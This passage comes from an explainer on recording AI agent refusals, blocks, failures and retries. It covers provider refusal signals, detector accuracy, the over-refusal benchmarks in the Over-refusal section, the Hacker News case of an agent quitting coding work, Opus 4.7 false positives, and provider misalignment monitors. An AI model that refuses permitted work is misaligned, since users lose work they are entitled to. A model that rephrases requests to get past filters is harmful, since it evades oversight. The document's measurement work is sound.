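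2. Which actions belong to this ticket? The buyer opens two tickets from Maria's account, lets the agent work on both at once, and has it pass part of the first to the log-analysis agent. The tool should produce two separate lists, with the analysis agent's search in the first one. A list that depends on the time, the session or the trace may look right when there is only one ticket, so this test needs two.

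3. What stopped the agent? The buyer runs the same ticket three times. In the first run, the payroll rule hides the rows. In the second, the search tool is broken and returns an empty list. In the third, an instruction in the prompt forbids searches of sign-in records. The agent may write much the same sentence each time, but the tool should give three different causes and the component responsible for each. If it can't identify the broken tool, it should give the cause as unknown. A tool that reports "stop" three times fails the test.

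4. Did Maria get what she asked for, and who decided that? All three of those tickets should count as unresolved. If a grader marks them as successes because the replies were polite, the buyer should ask to see its criteria and try to change them. The buyer should also include a ticket on which the agent searches correctly and there really were no sign-ins. An empty list is the right result there, so a grader that treats every empty list as a failure is no better.

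5. Does another tool read these records in the same way? The buyer exports the records to the company's SIEM and asks an analyst who has not seen the originals to answer the first three questions again. If her answers differ, the company needs written definitions for the fields before it relies on them. The buyer should repeat this test after the tool's next upgrade, in case an attribute has changed its name.

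## How to record refusals, blocks, failures and retries

An agent can leave a step undone because a rule forbade it, something broke, or the agent stopped trying. The outcome code must distinguish these cases, since a reply like the one Maria received would fit almost any of them.

### A list of outcome codes

| Outcome code | What happened | What emits the code | Example of the raw signal | Policy refusal? |
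|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider refusal | The model provider's safety classifier stopped the request or reply | Provider's API | Stop reason "refusal" | Yes |
| Model declined | The model wrote that it would not do the step | Nothing; a detector infers it from the text | Ordinary text, normal stop reason | Yes, if it judged the step impermissible |
| Filter block | A filter set up by the company stopped a prompt, tool call or reply | Filter or gateway | Error code "content_filter" | Yes |
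| Access denied | The target system rejected the action or withheld data | Target system | Status 403, or a success with rows withheld | Yes |
| Approval withheld | A person said no, or nobody answered | Approval tool | Rejection, or an expired request | No |
| Stopped for review | The provider's monitoring halted the agent | Provider's API | Error code "misalignment_policy_violation" | Depends on the review |
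| Gave up | The agent ended its run with the task unfinished | Agent's software or a grader | Normal final reply, no rule or fault on record | No |
| Tool failed | The tool crashed, timed out or rejected its input | Tool or gateway | Timeout, status 500 | No |
| Rate limit | The agent sent too many requests | Provider, gateway or target system | Status 429 | No |
| Length limit | The text reached its maximum length | Provider's API | Stop reason "max_tokens" | No |
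| Completed | The step took effect | Target system or provider | Status 200 with a full result | No |
| Unknown | No component reported what happened | Gateway | None | Unknown |

The record should keep the raw signal next to the code, because an HTTP status can have several meanings. Anthropic's API returns status 200 when a Claude model refuses. On Azure, status 400 can mean that a filter blocked the prompt or that the request was badly formed. Status 403 usually means that a system denied access, but OpenAI also uses it when its monitoring stops an agent.

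Tool failures need a separate code so that they don't count as refusals. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many turns, classifies a run as "indeterminate" if a broken tool or an interruption prevents a clear result. "Gave up" is harder to assign because it depends on finding no sign of a rule or a fault. The company would have coded Maria's ticket as "gave up" if the log store had not reported that it withheld her rows.

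Passing a ticket to a person does not need its own outcome code. A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed*, distinguishes four reasons for it: a rule requires a person, the agent tried and failed, the agent refused, or the user gave up on the agent and reached a person another way. Each adds a ticket to a person's queue, so the queue's length doesn't show which reason is becoming more common.

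### Why the target system should report a denial

The agent's final answer may not mention that a system denied it access. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with questions that the available passages could not answer. When the search tool refused and explained why, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of these questions on average, up from 24.4% with an ordinary search tool. Their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed, declining 3.2% instead of 1.4%. An instruction in the prompt worked better on those two models, raising the figure to 17.3%.

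Maria's log store returned an empty list instead of an explicit refusal. An agent that received this list might have told her that nobody had signed in from Lisbon. That reply contains no refusal phrase, so a developer could easily mistake it for a success.

### Refusals from Anthropic's API

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that its recent models include safety classifiers, which can stop a request before the model produces any output or partway through the reply. The API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". A details field usually gives one of five categories:

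| Category | What the request might do | Does Anthropic charge for a refusal before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | Enable biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Get the model to copy its internal reasoning into its reply | Yes |
| general_harms | Break another part of the usage policy | No |

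The category can also be null, so software should check the stop reason first. Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger the cyber category, and Maria's question about a suspicious sign-in could trigger it too. The restriction on competing models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms, so a refusal does not always mean a classifier detected a danger. Bills are a poor source for counting refusals because they omit some categories.

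A company trying to improve its records can trigger refusals in the reasoning category. For example, a developer might add a "reasoning" field to every tool call so that investigators can see why the agent made it. Anthropic lists this as a common cause of refusals and suggests asking for a short explanation or a summary of actions instead.

Some refusals look like successes. In a batch job, a refused request comes back marked "succeeded". On Anthropic's platform for managed agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", which usually means a finished reply, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, so software there has to check both the stop reason and the details field. If the model itself declines in words, the API returns ordinary text with no refusal signal.

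Anthropic warns that refusals will continue in the same conversation unless the developer removes or rephrases the turn that triggered the refusal, or clears the history. The agent's software sends the earlier conversation with each new request, so the classifier presumably checks the same text again. If the software leaves the turn in place and retries nine times, one passage can produce ten refusals. The record should show when the software removes a turn, because the agent may lose tool results it needed.

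### How fallback affects the counts

A developer can instead have the API run a refused request on another Claude model. The developer can use the model Anthropic recommends for that category, if there is one, or list up to three models to try in order. The response identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another. One request from the agent can involve more than one attempt, and the response's usage data lists them all.

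Only a classifier's refusal triggers this fallback. If the fallback model is over its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. Heavy traffic can therefore increase the number of refusals that reach users, even though the classifier stops the same share of requests.

After a fallback, the API sends later turns of that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These turns contain no takeover marker, because no model refused them. A company that counts only the markers will underestimate how many turns the fallback model handled.

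Anthropic advises logging one event for each refusal and one for each response from a fallback model, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. If the fallback model also answers later turns in the same conversation, those extra responses can hide the gap. Suppose classifiers refuse ten requests, the fallback model answers eight, and it then answers three more turns in each of those eight conversations. The log has ten refusals and 32 fallback responses, so the comparison misses the two unanswered requests. Counting the later turns separately leaves eight fallback responses to compare with the ten refusals.

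### Signals from OpenAI, Google and Azure

OpenAI's API reference, Google's *Safety and content filters* and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describe different signals:

| Provider | Blocked request | Stopped reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Error code, such as "cyber_policy" | Incomplete response with the reason "content_filter" |
| Google | Block reason in the prompt feedback | Finish reason, such as "SAFETY" or "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" |
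| Azure | Status 400 with the code "content_filter" | Finish reason "content_filter" |

OpenAI's API can return a refusal in a separate part of the message, labelled "refusal", so software can find it without searching the text for refusal phrases.

OpenAI's cyber checks can stop work unrelated to the suspicious request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke access to a model after a certain amount of suspicious activity. If the customer gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, the block can apply to one person. Otherwise it can apply to the whole organisation, and one employee's requests could stop work on every ticket. OpenAI recommends making the identifier by hashing an email address or internal ID, which is easy for a company that already records the principal.

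The monitoring behind the "stopped for review" code checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions correctly, for example before it deletes data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that a flag does not prove the agent did anything wrong, and that software should not retry automatically. The check runs alongside the agent, so an action may already have taken effect when the error arrives. If the agent posts a comment and OpenAI then stops the conversation, the comment's outcome code should still be "completed". Coverage depends on how the agent connects. Some requests to OpenAI's Responses API can only produce alerts, and this system does not monitor the older Chat Completions API.

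OpenAI also uses a form of fallback. Its *Cyber Safety* page describes rerouting requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, after a safety flag. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line tool told users that their requests had been rerouted.

Google's "OTHER" code covers several causes, including an unsupported language, so it should not automatically count as a policy refusal. Google's adjustable content filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, so a company that moves to one of these models from an older one may stop receiving "SAFETY" codes. It can avoid this by setting the filter thresholds itself.

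On Azure, a request can go through without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response still has status 200 but includes an error called "content_filter_error". A drop in filter blocks might therefore mean the filter was not running.

Companies can also set their own filters. Microsoft offers checks for agents at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. An agent's filter settings completely replace those on its model. The record should include the filter's name and the point at which it acted. *The Refusal Audit*, from tianpan.co, points out that a filter at the gateway can replace a good answer with a refusal after the model has finished. The model's own log would then show no refusal.

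### Detecting refusals in ordinary text

When a model declines in its own words, the company has to classify the text. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three methods: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained on refusals, and asking another language model to judge the reply.

Phrase matching takes little compute, but it can flag replies that aren't refusals and miss ones that are. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a medical question that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and then offers advice. A search for "sorry" would count that reply as a refusal, and would miss a model that declines by politely changing the subject.

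*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared all three methods with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison using XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

| Detector | Replies tested | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 200 from 32 models | 77.5% |
| SORRY-Bench, a trained classifier | Same 200 | 90.0% |
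| GPT-4o as judge | Same 200 | 94.0% |
| Phrase list | XSTest | 90.0% |
| WildGuard, a trained classifier | XSTest | 96.3% |

The phrase list missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the 200 replies. The two human annotators agreed on 90.5% of these replies, so GPT-4o's 94.0% is about as good as the test can measure. Phrase lists do much better on XSTest, so a published error rate may not apply to another company's models and requests.

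A trained classifier isn't always the better choice either. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching for fine-tuned models. For a base model it gave a higher rate (3.2% versus 0.4%), probably because base models don't use the standard refusal phrases.

False positives matter more when refusals are rare. In the test of 200 replies, the SORRY-Bench classifier wrongly flagged about 13 of the 106 replies that weren't refusals. With the same error rates, if 200 of 10,000 replies were refusals, it would correctly flag about 185 of them and wrongly flag about 1,200 other replies. The number of false positives should be lower in practice, because replies about password resets are probably easier to classify than replies to biosecurity questions. A company can estimate its own false positive rate by labelling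 a few hundred of its replies.

Much also depends on what the judge's instructions count as a refusal:

- An empty reply counts as a refusal in *VoiceAgentBench* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, though, Claude models sometimes return an empty reply because a developer has added text after a tool result, which is a formatting fault.
- A message that cites technical problems does not count in the judge for AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to agents, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces it.
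- A request for clarification is "ambiguous" in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), so it lowers the refusal rate slightly by adding to the total.
- A reply can give two reasons at once. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B refused 11.7% of harmful prompts by citing both the harm and its lack of tools. A detector with one label per reply would lose one of them.

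The AgentHarm scorer treats a whole run as refused if the judge flags any one message. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, the scorer will wrongly count about 18% of twenty-message runs as refused.

For partial refusals, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a shutdown that also rejects safe related requests). Level 2 covers replies that hedge, leave out key details or offer a safe alternative. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) warns that a judging model may itself refuse to judge, so the company should log a judge's failure separately from its verdict. The company should also mark any code that comes from a detector as "inferred" and record the detector's version.

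### Over-refusal

An over-refusal is a policy refusal of a request that the policy, correctly applied, would have allowed. Identifying one requires a reviewer or a test with a known correct answer.

Asif and colleagues' benchmark provides such a test for agents. Its 35 scenarios each set out what the agent may do, and the scoring compares this with what the agent did. The results below are for six of the 13 models:

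| Model | Over-refusal (%) | Unsafe completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33 | 58 |

In the agent benchmark, the models that over-refused more also carried out more prohibited actions, with a rank correlation of about 0.87 across all 13 models. Perhaps the weaker models lose track of what the policy permits over a long task and make both kinds of mistake. *The Refusal Audit* cites an earlier benchmark of 32 models, OR-Bench, in which models with higher safety scores also refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89. That earlier result fits the common assumption that models that refuse more are safer, but the agent result does not.

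Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and at least one pair of figures needs explaining. Llama-3.3-70B scores 97 for completing permitted tasks and 10 for over-refusal. These add up to 107, but the total could not exceed 100 if both were percentages of the same tasks.

Evidence from security work is closer to Maria's case. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs. The prompts were single questions to three models from 2024, and the pattern matching used to detect refusals also counted vague advice, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

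Stating that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention, refusals of the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Their main results don't include a control that repeated the prompts unchanged, so some of the fall may come from ordinary variation between attempts. But a company should not expect a sentence such as "you are authorised to do this" to prevent refusals. It should put authority in the delegation record and in the target system's access rules.

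The log store applied Monday's rule correctly, so Maria's own ticket was not an over-refusal. The rule may have been too broad, since it also blocked a report of a possible break-in, but rewriting the rule would fix that. Reviewers should therefore distinguish between correct refusals, over-refusals and correct refusals under a bad rule. Their verdict needs its own field, because they may reach it weeks after the log store supplied the outcome code.

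### Kinds of retry

A retry is another attempt at a step that did not succeed. Agents retry for several reasons, so a single count would mix retries after a brief network fault with attempts to get round a refusal.

| Kind of retry | What went wrong | What changes in the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Network failure, overload or rate limit | Only the time |
| Changed input | A tool rejected its arguments or returned nothing useful, or a length limit cut off the call | The arguments or the limit |
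| Rephrasing | A model, classifier or filter refused | The wording |
| Fallback | A model refused or failed | The model |
| Loop | The agent is stuck | Nothing that matters |

Retrying is usually harmless for a search but not for an action that changes something. If the ticketing system posts the agent's comment and the connection then fails, a retry will post the comment again. After a timeout, the outcome code should be "unknown" until the agent's software has checked whether the action succeeded.

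Rephrasing deserves more attention, because an agent that rewrites a request until a filter accepts it may be correcting an over-refusal or evading a rule. The same applies to an agent that looks for payroll data in a second system after the first denied access. Anthropic says that resending a refused request to the same model usually gets another refusal, so doing this is rarely worthwhile.

Software can look for loops by comparing records. Three consecutive calls to the same tool with the same arguments and result are a reasonable warning sign, although an agent checking whether a long job has finished will produce the same pattern. Continuing a paused response isn't a retry. When Anthropic's own tools, such as web search, reach their limit of ten rounds in one request, the API returns "pause_turn" and the agent's software sends the response back so the model can continue.

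### Linking attempts to one task

Each step needs a number that stays the same across retries. The record of each attempt needs its own number, the kind of retry and a link to the previous attempt. The agent's software can assign the step number, and the delegation number connects the steps of a task.

With these fields, a company can report refusals per attempt and per step. Suppose a model refuses five of 100 steps, and the agent's software sends each refused request three more times without success. The log contains 20 refusals in 115 attempts, or 17.4%, but only 5% of the steps were refused. If a developer turned off the retries, the refusal rate per attempt would fall to 5%, but users would notice no difference.

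### One ticket from start to finish

Suppose that after Maria's telephone call, an analyst lets the agent read her payroll sign-ins and restarts it on the ticket. The analyst's grant, D-331, has D-317 as its parent, so both sessions belong to the same task. Suppose also that Model A has a safety classifier and a fallback like Anthropic's.

| Session | Step and attempt | What the agent tried | Outcome code | Raw signal | Kind of retry |
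|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1.1 | Read the ticket | Completed | Status 200, 1 ticket | |
| Morning | 2.1 | Find Maria in the directory | Completed | Status 200, 1 person | |
| Morning | 3.1 | Search 7 days of sign-ins | Access denied | Status 200, 0 rows, withheld under policy 12 | |
| Morning | 3.2 | Search 30 days | Access denied | Status 200, 0 rows, withheld under policy 12 | Changed input |
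| Morning | 4.1 | Work out who used the account | Gave up (inferred) | Stop reason "stop", no answer found | |
| Morning | 5.1 | Comment on the ticket | Completed | Status 200, 1 comment | |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | Search 30 days with the new grant | Tool failed | Timeout after 30 seconds | Changed input |
| Afternoon | 3.4 | Search 30 days | Completed | Status 200, 61 rows | Repeat |
| Afternoon | 4.2 | Work out who used the account | Provider refusal | Takeover marker, category "cyber" | Changed input |
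| Afternoon | 4.3 | Same request, on Model B | Completed | Model B named in the response | Fallback |
| Afternoon | 6.1 | Lock Maria's account | Approval withheld | Request expired after 30 minutes | |

The agent made eleven attempts at six steps. Three attempts ended in policy refusals, two from the log store and one from the provider. A search for refusal phrases would have found only the morning's comment, which the ticketing system posted successfully.

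By the end of the afternoon, the agent had completed both refused steps, using the analyst's grant and the second model. The ticket was still unresolved because nobody had answered the request to lock the account. The security team could reduce such cases by naming a second approver, but this would not change the refusal rate.

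## Why a rising refusal or retry rate can mean a new policy or a degraded model

Once every attempt has an outcome code, the company can calculate what share of its tickets end in a policy refusal each week. Suppose the share rises from 2.9% to 6.7%. The security team and the agent's developers may disagree about the cause, which could be the new model, a rule the security team added, or a change in the problems employees bring to the agent.

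### The mix of tickets and the rate for each type

The overall refusal rate is a weighted average. Each type of ticket has its own refusal rate, and its weight is its share of all tickets. If s is a type's share and r is its refusal rate, the overall rate R for n types is:

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

R can rise because the shares have changed, because the rates have changed, or both. Say the IT-support agent handles 10,000 tickets a week, and 1% of routine tickets and 20% of security tickets end in a refusal:

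| Week | Routine tickets | Refused | Security tickets | Refused | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 200 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7,000 | 70 | 3,000 | 600 | 6.7% |

Nothing in the agent changed between the two weeks. Perhaps a wave of fraudulent emails led more people to report suspicious sign-ins.

The overall rate would also have reached 6.7% with the same mix of tickets if the refusal rate had risen from 20% to 58% on security tickets, or from 1% to 5.2% on routine ones. The company might respond to the emails by adding staff to the security queue, but if more than half of security tickets were ending in refusals, it would need to find out what had happened to the agent.

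Often both the shares and the rates change. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the overall change between them. The part due to shares is the sum of each type's change in share multiplied by the average of its old and new rates. The part due to rates is the sum of each type's change in rate multiplied by the average of its old and new shares. The two parts always add up to the overall change.

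For example, suppose security tickets go from 10% to 20% of the total while their refusal rate goes from 20% to 30%, and the rate for routine tickets stays at 1%. The overall rate rises by 3.9 points, from 2.9% to 6.8%. By Kitagawa's method, which averages the old and new values, the new mix accounts for 2.4 points and the higher refusal rate for security tickets accounts for 1.5. An analyst would attribute 1.9 points to the mix using only the old rates, or 2.9 using only the new ones.

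The overall refusal rate can rise even when the rate for every ticket type falls. If a model update cut refusals to 0.8% of routine tickets and 18% of security tickets in the second week, the overall rate would still be 6.0%, about twice the first week's figure. A manager who saw only the overall rate might undo an update that had helped.

The answer also depends on how finely the company divides its tickets. The 20% refusal rate for "security tickets" in the example might combine 800 reports of suspicious sign-ins, refused at 10%, with 200 requests to analyse malware, refused at 60%. If the mix shifted to 500 of each, the combined rate would rise to 35%, and an analyst who treated them as one type would conclude that the agent had become more likely to refuse. Finer categories avoid this mistake but make the rates noisier. For a type with 20 tickets a week, one extra refusal raises the rate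 by five percentage points.

Even a correct decomposition shows only where the rate changed, not why. For example, a higher refusal rate on malware requests could come from a stricter classifier or from a model that has become worse at recognising legitimate work.

### What retries do to the figures

The calculation so far counts tickets. Suppose instead that the dashboard counts requests, each ticket normally takes one request, and the agent's software retries every refused ticket three times without success. In the first week, the 290 refused tickets would add 870 retries, so the log would contain 10,870 requests and 1,160 refusals. The refusal rate would be 10.7% per request but still 2.9% per ticket.

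Retries also make real changes look larger. With the second week's mix, the rate per request would be 22.3%, so an increase of 3.8 points per ticket would look like an increase of nearly 12 points per request.

The retry count is ambiguous in the same way as the refusal count. Those 870 retries could equally come from 870 tickets on which a search timed out once and then worked. Those employees would get their answers slightly late, whereas 290 refused tickets would leave 290 people without an answer.

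### Causes of a change

The table below lists common causes and the usual effects of each. "Completions" means the share of tickets the agent finishes. The directions are inferred from how agents work, not measured, so individual cases can differ.

| Side | Cause | Refusals | Retries | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The provider changes its usage policy or classifier | Rise or fall in one category, often overnight | Move with refusals if the software resends or rephrases | Fall if the policy is stricter, unless a fallback model does the work |
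| Policy | The company changes a rule or filter | Rise or fall at one system or filter | Rise if the agent looks for another route | Fall for tickets that need what the rule withholds |
| Policy | An administrator narrows the agent's permissions | Rise at one system, if it reports denials | Rise as the agent tries other inputs | Fall for tickets that use that system |
| Use | Different people use the agent, or use it for different work | Overall rate moves, rate for each type stays the same | Move with the mix | Overall share moves, share for each type stays the same |
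| Use | Someone misuses the agent | Rise for a few principals | Rise, with changed wording | Little change for everyone else, unless the provider suspends the company |
| Degradation | New model version | Rise or fall | Rise if the model makes more mistakes | Fall |
| Degradation | Fault in how the provider runs the model | Little change | Rise | Fall, sometimes for only some users |
| Degradation | Edited prompt | Rise or fall | Rise or fall | Fall |
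| Degradation | Changed or broken tool | Little change, but refusal phrases may become more common | Rise | Fall for tickets that use the tool |

Misuse can be hard to recognise when its effects spread to other people. When OpenAI suspends a whole organisation over suspicious cyber activity, it tells customers to contact support if they need access back before seven days are up. One employee's requests could therefore make refusals jump across every type of ticket, then fall again a week later. A developer who had edited the prompt in the meantime might think the edit had fixed the problem.

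Degradation can also lower the refusal rate. Suppose a broken directory tool ends 30% of security tickets before the agent reaches the step where it might refuse. Of 1,000 tickets, 700 reach that step, and the agent refuses 20% of them, or 140. The refusal rate falls from 20% to 14%, which looks like an improvement, but completions fall from 800 to 560. A model that loses track of its instructions could also refuse less because it has stopped following a rule. Completions might then rise, and only checking the agent's actions against its permissions would reveal the problem.

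Some changes involve both policy refusals and model degradation. If a new model version starts to refuse harmless questions about malware, each refusal is a policy refusal, but the update is also a degradation because the agent completes fewer permitted tasks. Either label alone would leave out part of the explanation, so an engineer can record the refusals as over-refusals and the update as their cause.

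### An early argument about whether a model had got worse

People have confused changed behaviour with lost ability since at least 2023. That year, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. GPT-4 answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and it became far worse at identifying whether a number was prime.

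Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all the numbers in the original test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test measured a change in which way the model guessed. They also pointed out that the study counted code as failing when the model had only added formatting marks around it. Both mistakes are still easy to make, although the models are long out of date.

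### Six faults at Anthropic

The best public accounts of degraded models are two detailed postmortems from Anthropic. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in how the company ran its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes Anthropic made in March and April 2026 to its coding agent, Claude Code. Those changes also affected two related products.

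| What went wrong | Began | Fixed | Days | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers, repeatedly for some people |
| A wrong setting corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug could drop the likeliest next token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 | Inconsistent quality |
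| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Claude Code deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| A new line in the prompt limited the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

The day counts run from the start of each problem to its first fix, so they are an upper limit on the time to diagnosis for the models fixed on those dates. Anthropic says it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deleted reasoning. It had reduced the reasoning on purpose, so it did not have to search for the cause of that problem, but it took 34 days to decide that the change had been a mistake.

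Neither postmortem mentions a rise in refusals. A company that watched only its refusal rate would probably have missed all six problems. It would have had a better chance of catching them if it had also tracked completed tasks and repeated tool calls.

#### A change in shares that did harm

The routing fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

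The weighted average from the ticket example applies here, with servers in place of ticket types. Suppose the wrong servers gave a poor answer 30% of the time and the right ones 5% of the time. (Anthropic did not publish these rates.) The overall share of poor answers would have risen from 5.2% to 9.0%, although neither group of servers had got worse. A customer couldn't see the servers, so she would have divided her requests by type and probably found more poor answers in several types. The change in the mix of servers was itself the fault, whereas a change in the mix of tickets may be harmless.

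The harm was also uneven, because once a request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some users saw repeated problems, while others saw none and could reasonably say that the model was fine.

#### What misled Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's engineers were dealing with three overlapping faults that caused different symptoms on different platforms, and together these looked like random variation. The compiler bug was especially confusing because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

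A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding that bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. In a list of recent changes, the removal would have looked like a repair, so an investigator looking for what had broken the model could easily have skipped it.

The timing of complaints was a better clue. They spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because such changes were routine. Its evaluations had also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, particularly when users had not submitted them as feedback.

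Users began reporting worse answers in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. According to its status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the root causes. That was 38 days after the routing fault began.

#### What misled Anthropic in 2026

The Claude Code problems affected different users on different dates, so their combined effect again looked like a general, uneven decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints.

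Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and later made the setting easier to see, but most kept the default. A log of the model's name and version would not have shown the change, because the model was the same. The record should therefore include settings such as effort.

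Claude Code deleted the reasoning because of a bug in a change meant to save money on conversations that had been idle for over an hour. It was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so on every later turn, so the model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier steps. This would probably appear in an agent's records as repeated tool calls with no failed step before them. The bug also stopped the software from reusing stored input, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

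The faulty change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff and customers were using different builds of the program.

The line in the prompt set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, usually, 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations.

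In one of the more useful outside investigations, InfoQ reports, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code before changing it to making edits first. InfoQ cautions that the postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims, though the symptoms match closely. She didn't need refusals or error codes to detect the change in behaviour, because it showed in the order of reads and edits.

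### A new model and a new classifier together

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with an updated classifier for its usage policy and added the length limits to Claude Code's prompt. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge of false positives reported by users.

*Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a post on the forum for Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, reports a usage-policy error on every action. The project was internal software that had worked with Opus 4.6 for a few weeks. The change of model was the obvious explanation, but the error message cited the policy, and the user had received the new model and the policy at the same time.

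Another user, in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), got the error when asking for trivial edits, such as changing a flag from true to false. The user reported that the error became more frequent even when they repeated exactly the same prompt. A classifier may have become stricter within a short time, or it may have been reacting to earlier text in the same conversation; the post doesn't show which. It is also unclear which model produced the errors, because the post's model field reads "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)".

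These posts show that some people couldn't do ordinary work, but not how many. They also show why a team that noticed more trouble with Claude Code after 16 April could have had difficulty finding the cause. Going back to Opus 4.6 would probably have reduced the refusals, but the code might still have been worse than before, because the prompt's length limits affected Opus 4.6 too.

### Refusals that came from a hidden instruction

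An edited prompt can produce refusals that look like the model's own judgement. In *Regression*, a Hacker News post, a developer describes using Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, to write code. Every time an agent read a file, the service added an instruction to check it for malware. The agent would conclude that the file was safe, but then interpret the same instruction as forbidding it to write any code. It would then quit, and Anthropic still charged for the session.

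Because the request was refused and the stated concern was security, a developer could easily have blamed a stricter policy or a more cautious model. By this account, the cause was a badly worded instruction that the developer had not written. The prompt version in the company's own records would have been the same before and after, because the service added the instruction later. Only the full input to the model would have shown that instruction.

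The post's title calls the problem a regression, meaning that it had returned after an earlier fix. The developer believes Anthropic fixed it the first time only because of a discussion on Hacker News. This is one customer's description, and the developer doesn't say how long the diagnosis took or how many sessions were affected. Still, the agent's behaviour fits the definition of an over-refusal, since the agent had already found nothing wrong with the file.

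### Policies that looked like degradation

In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to the older GPT-5.2 after a cyber-safety flag. OpenAI acknowledged that its automated monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. At the time, most of its checks applied to whole accounts, though it planned to move to checking individual requests.

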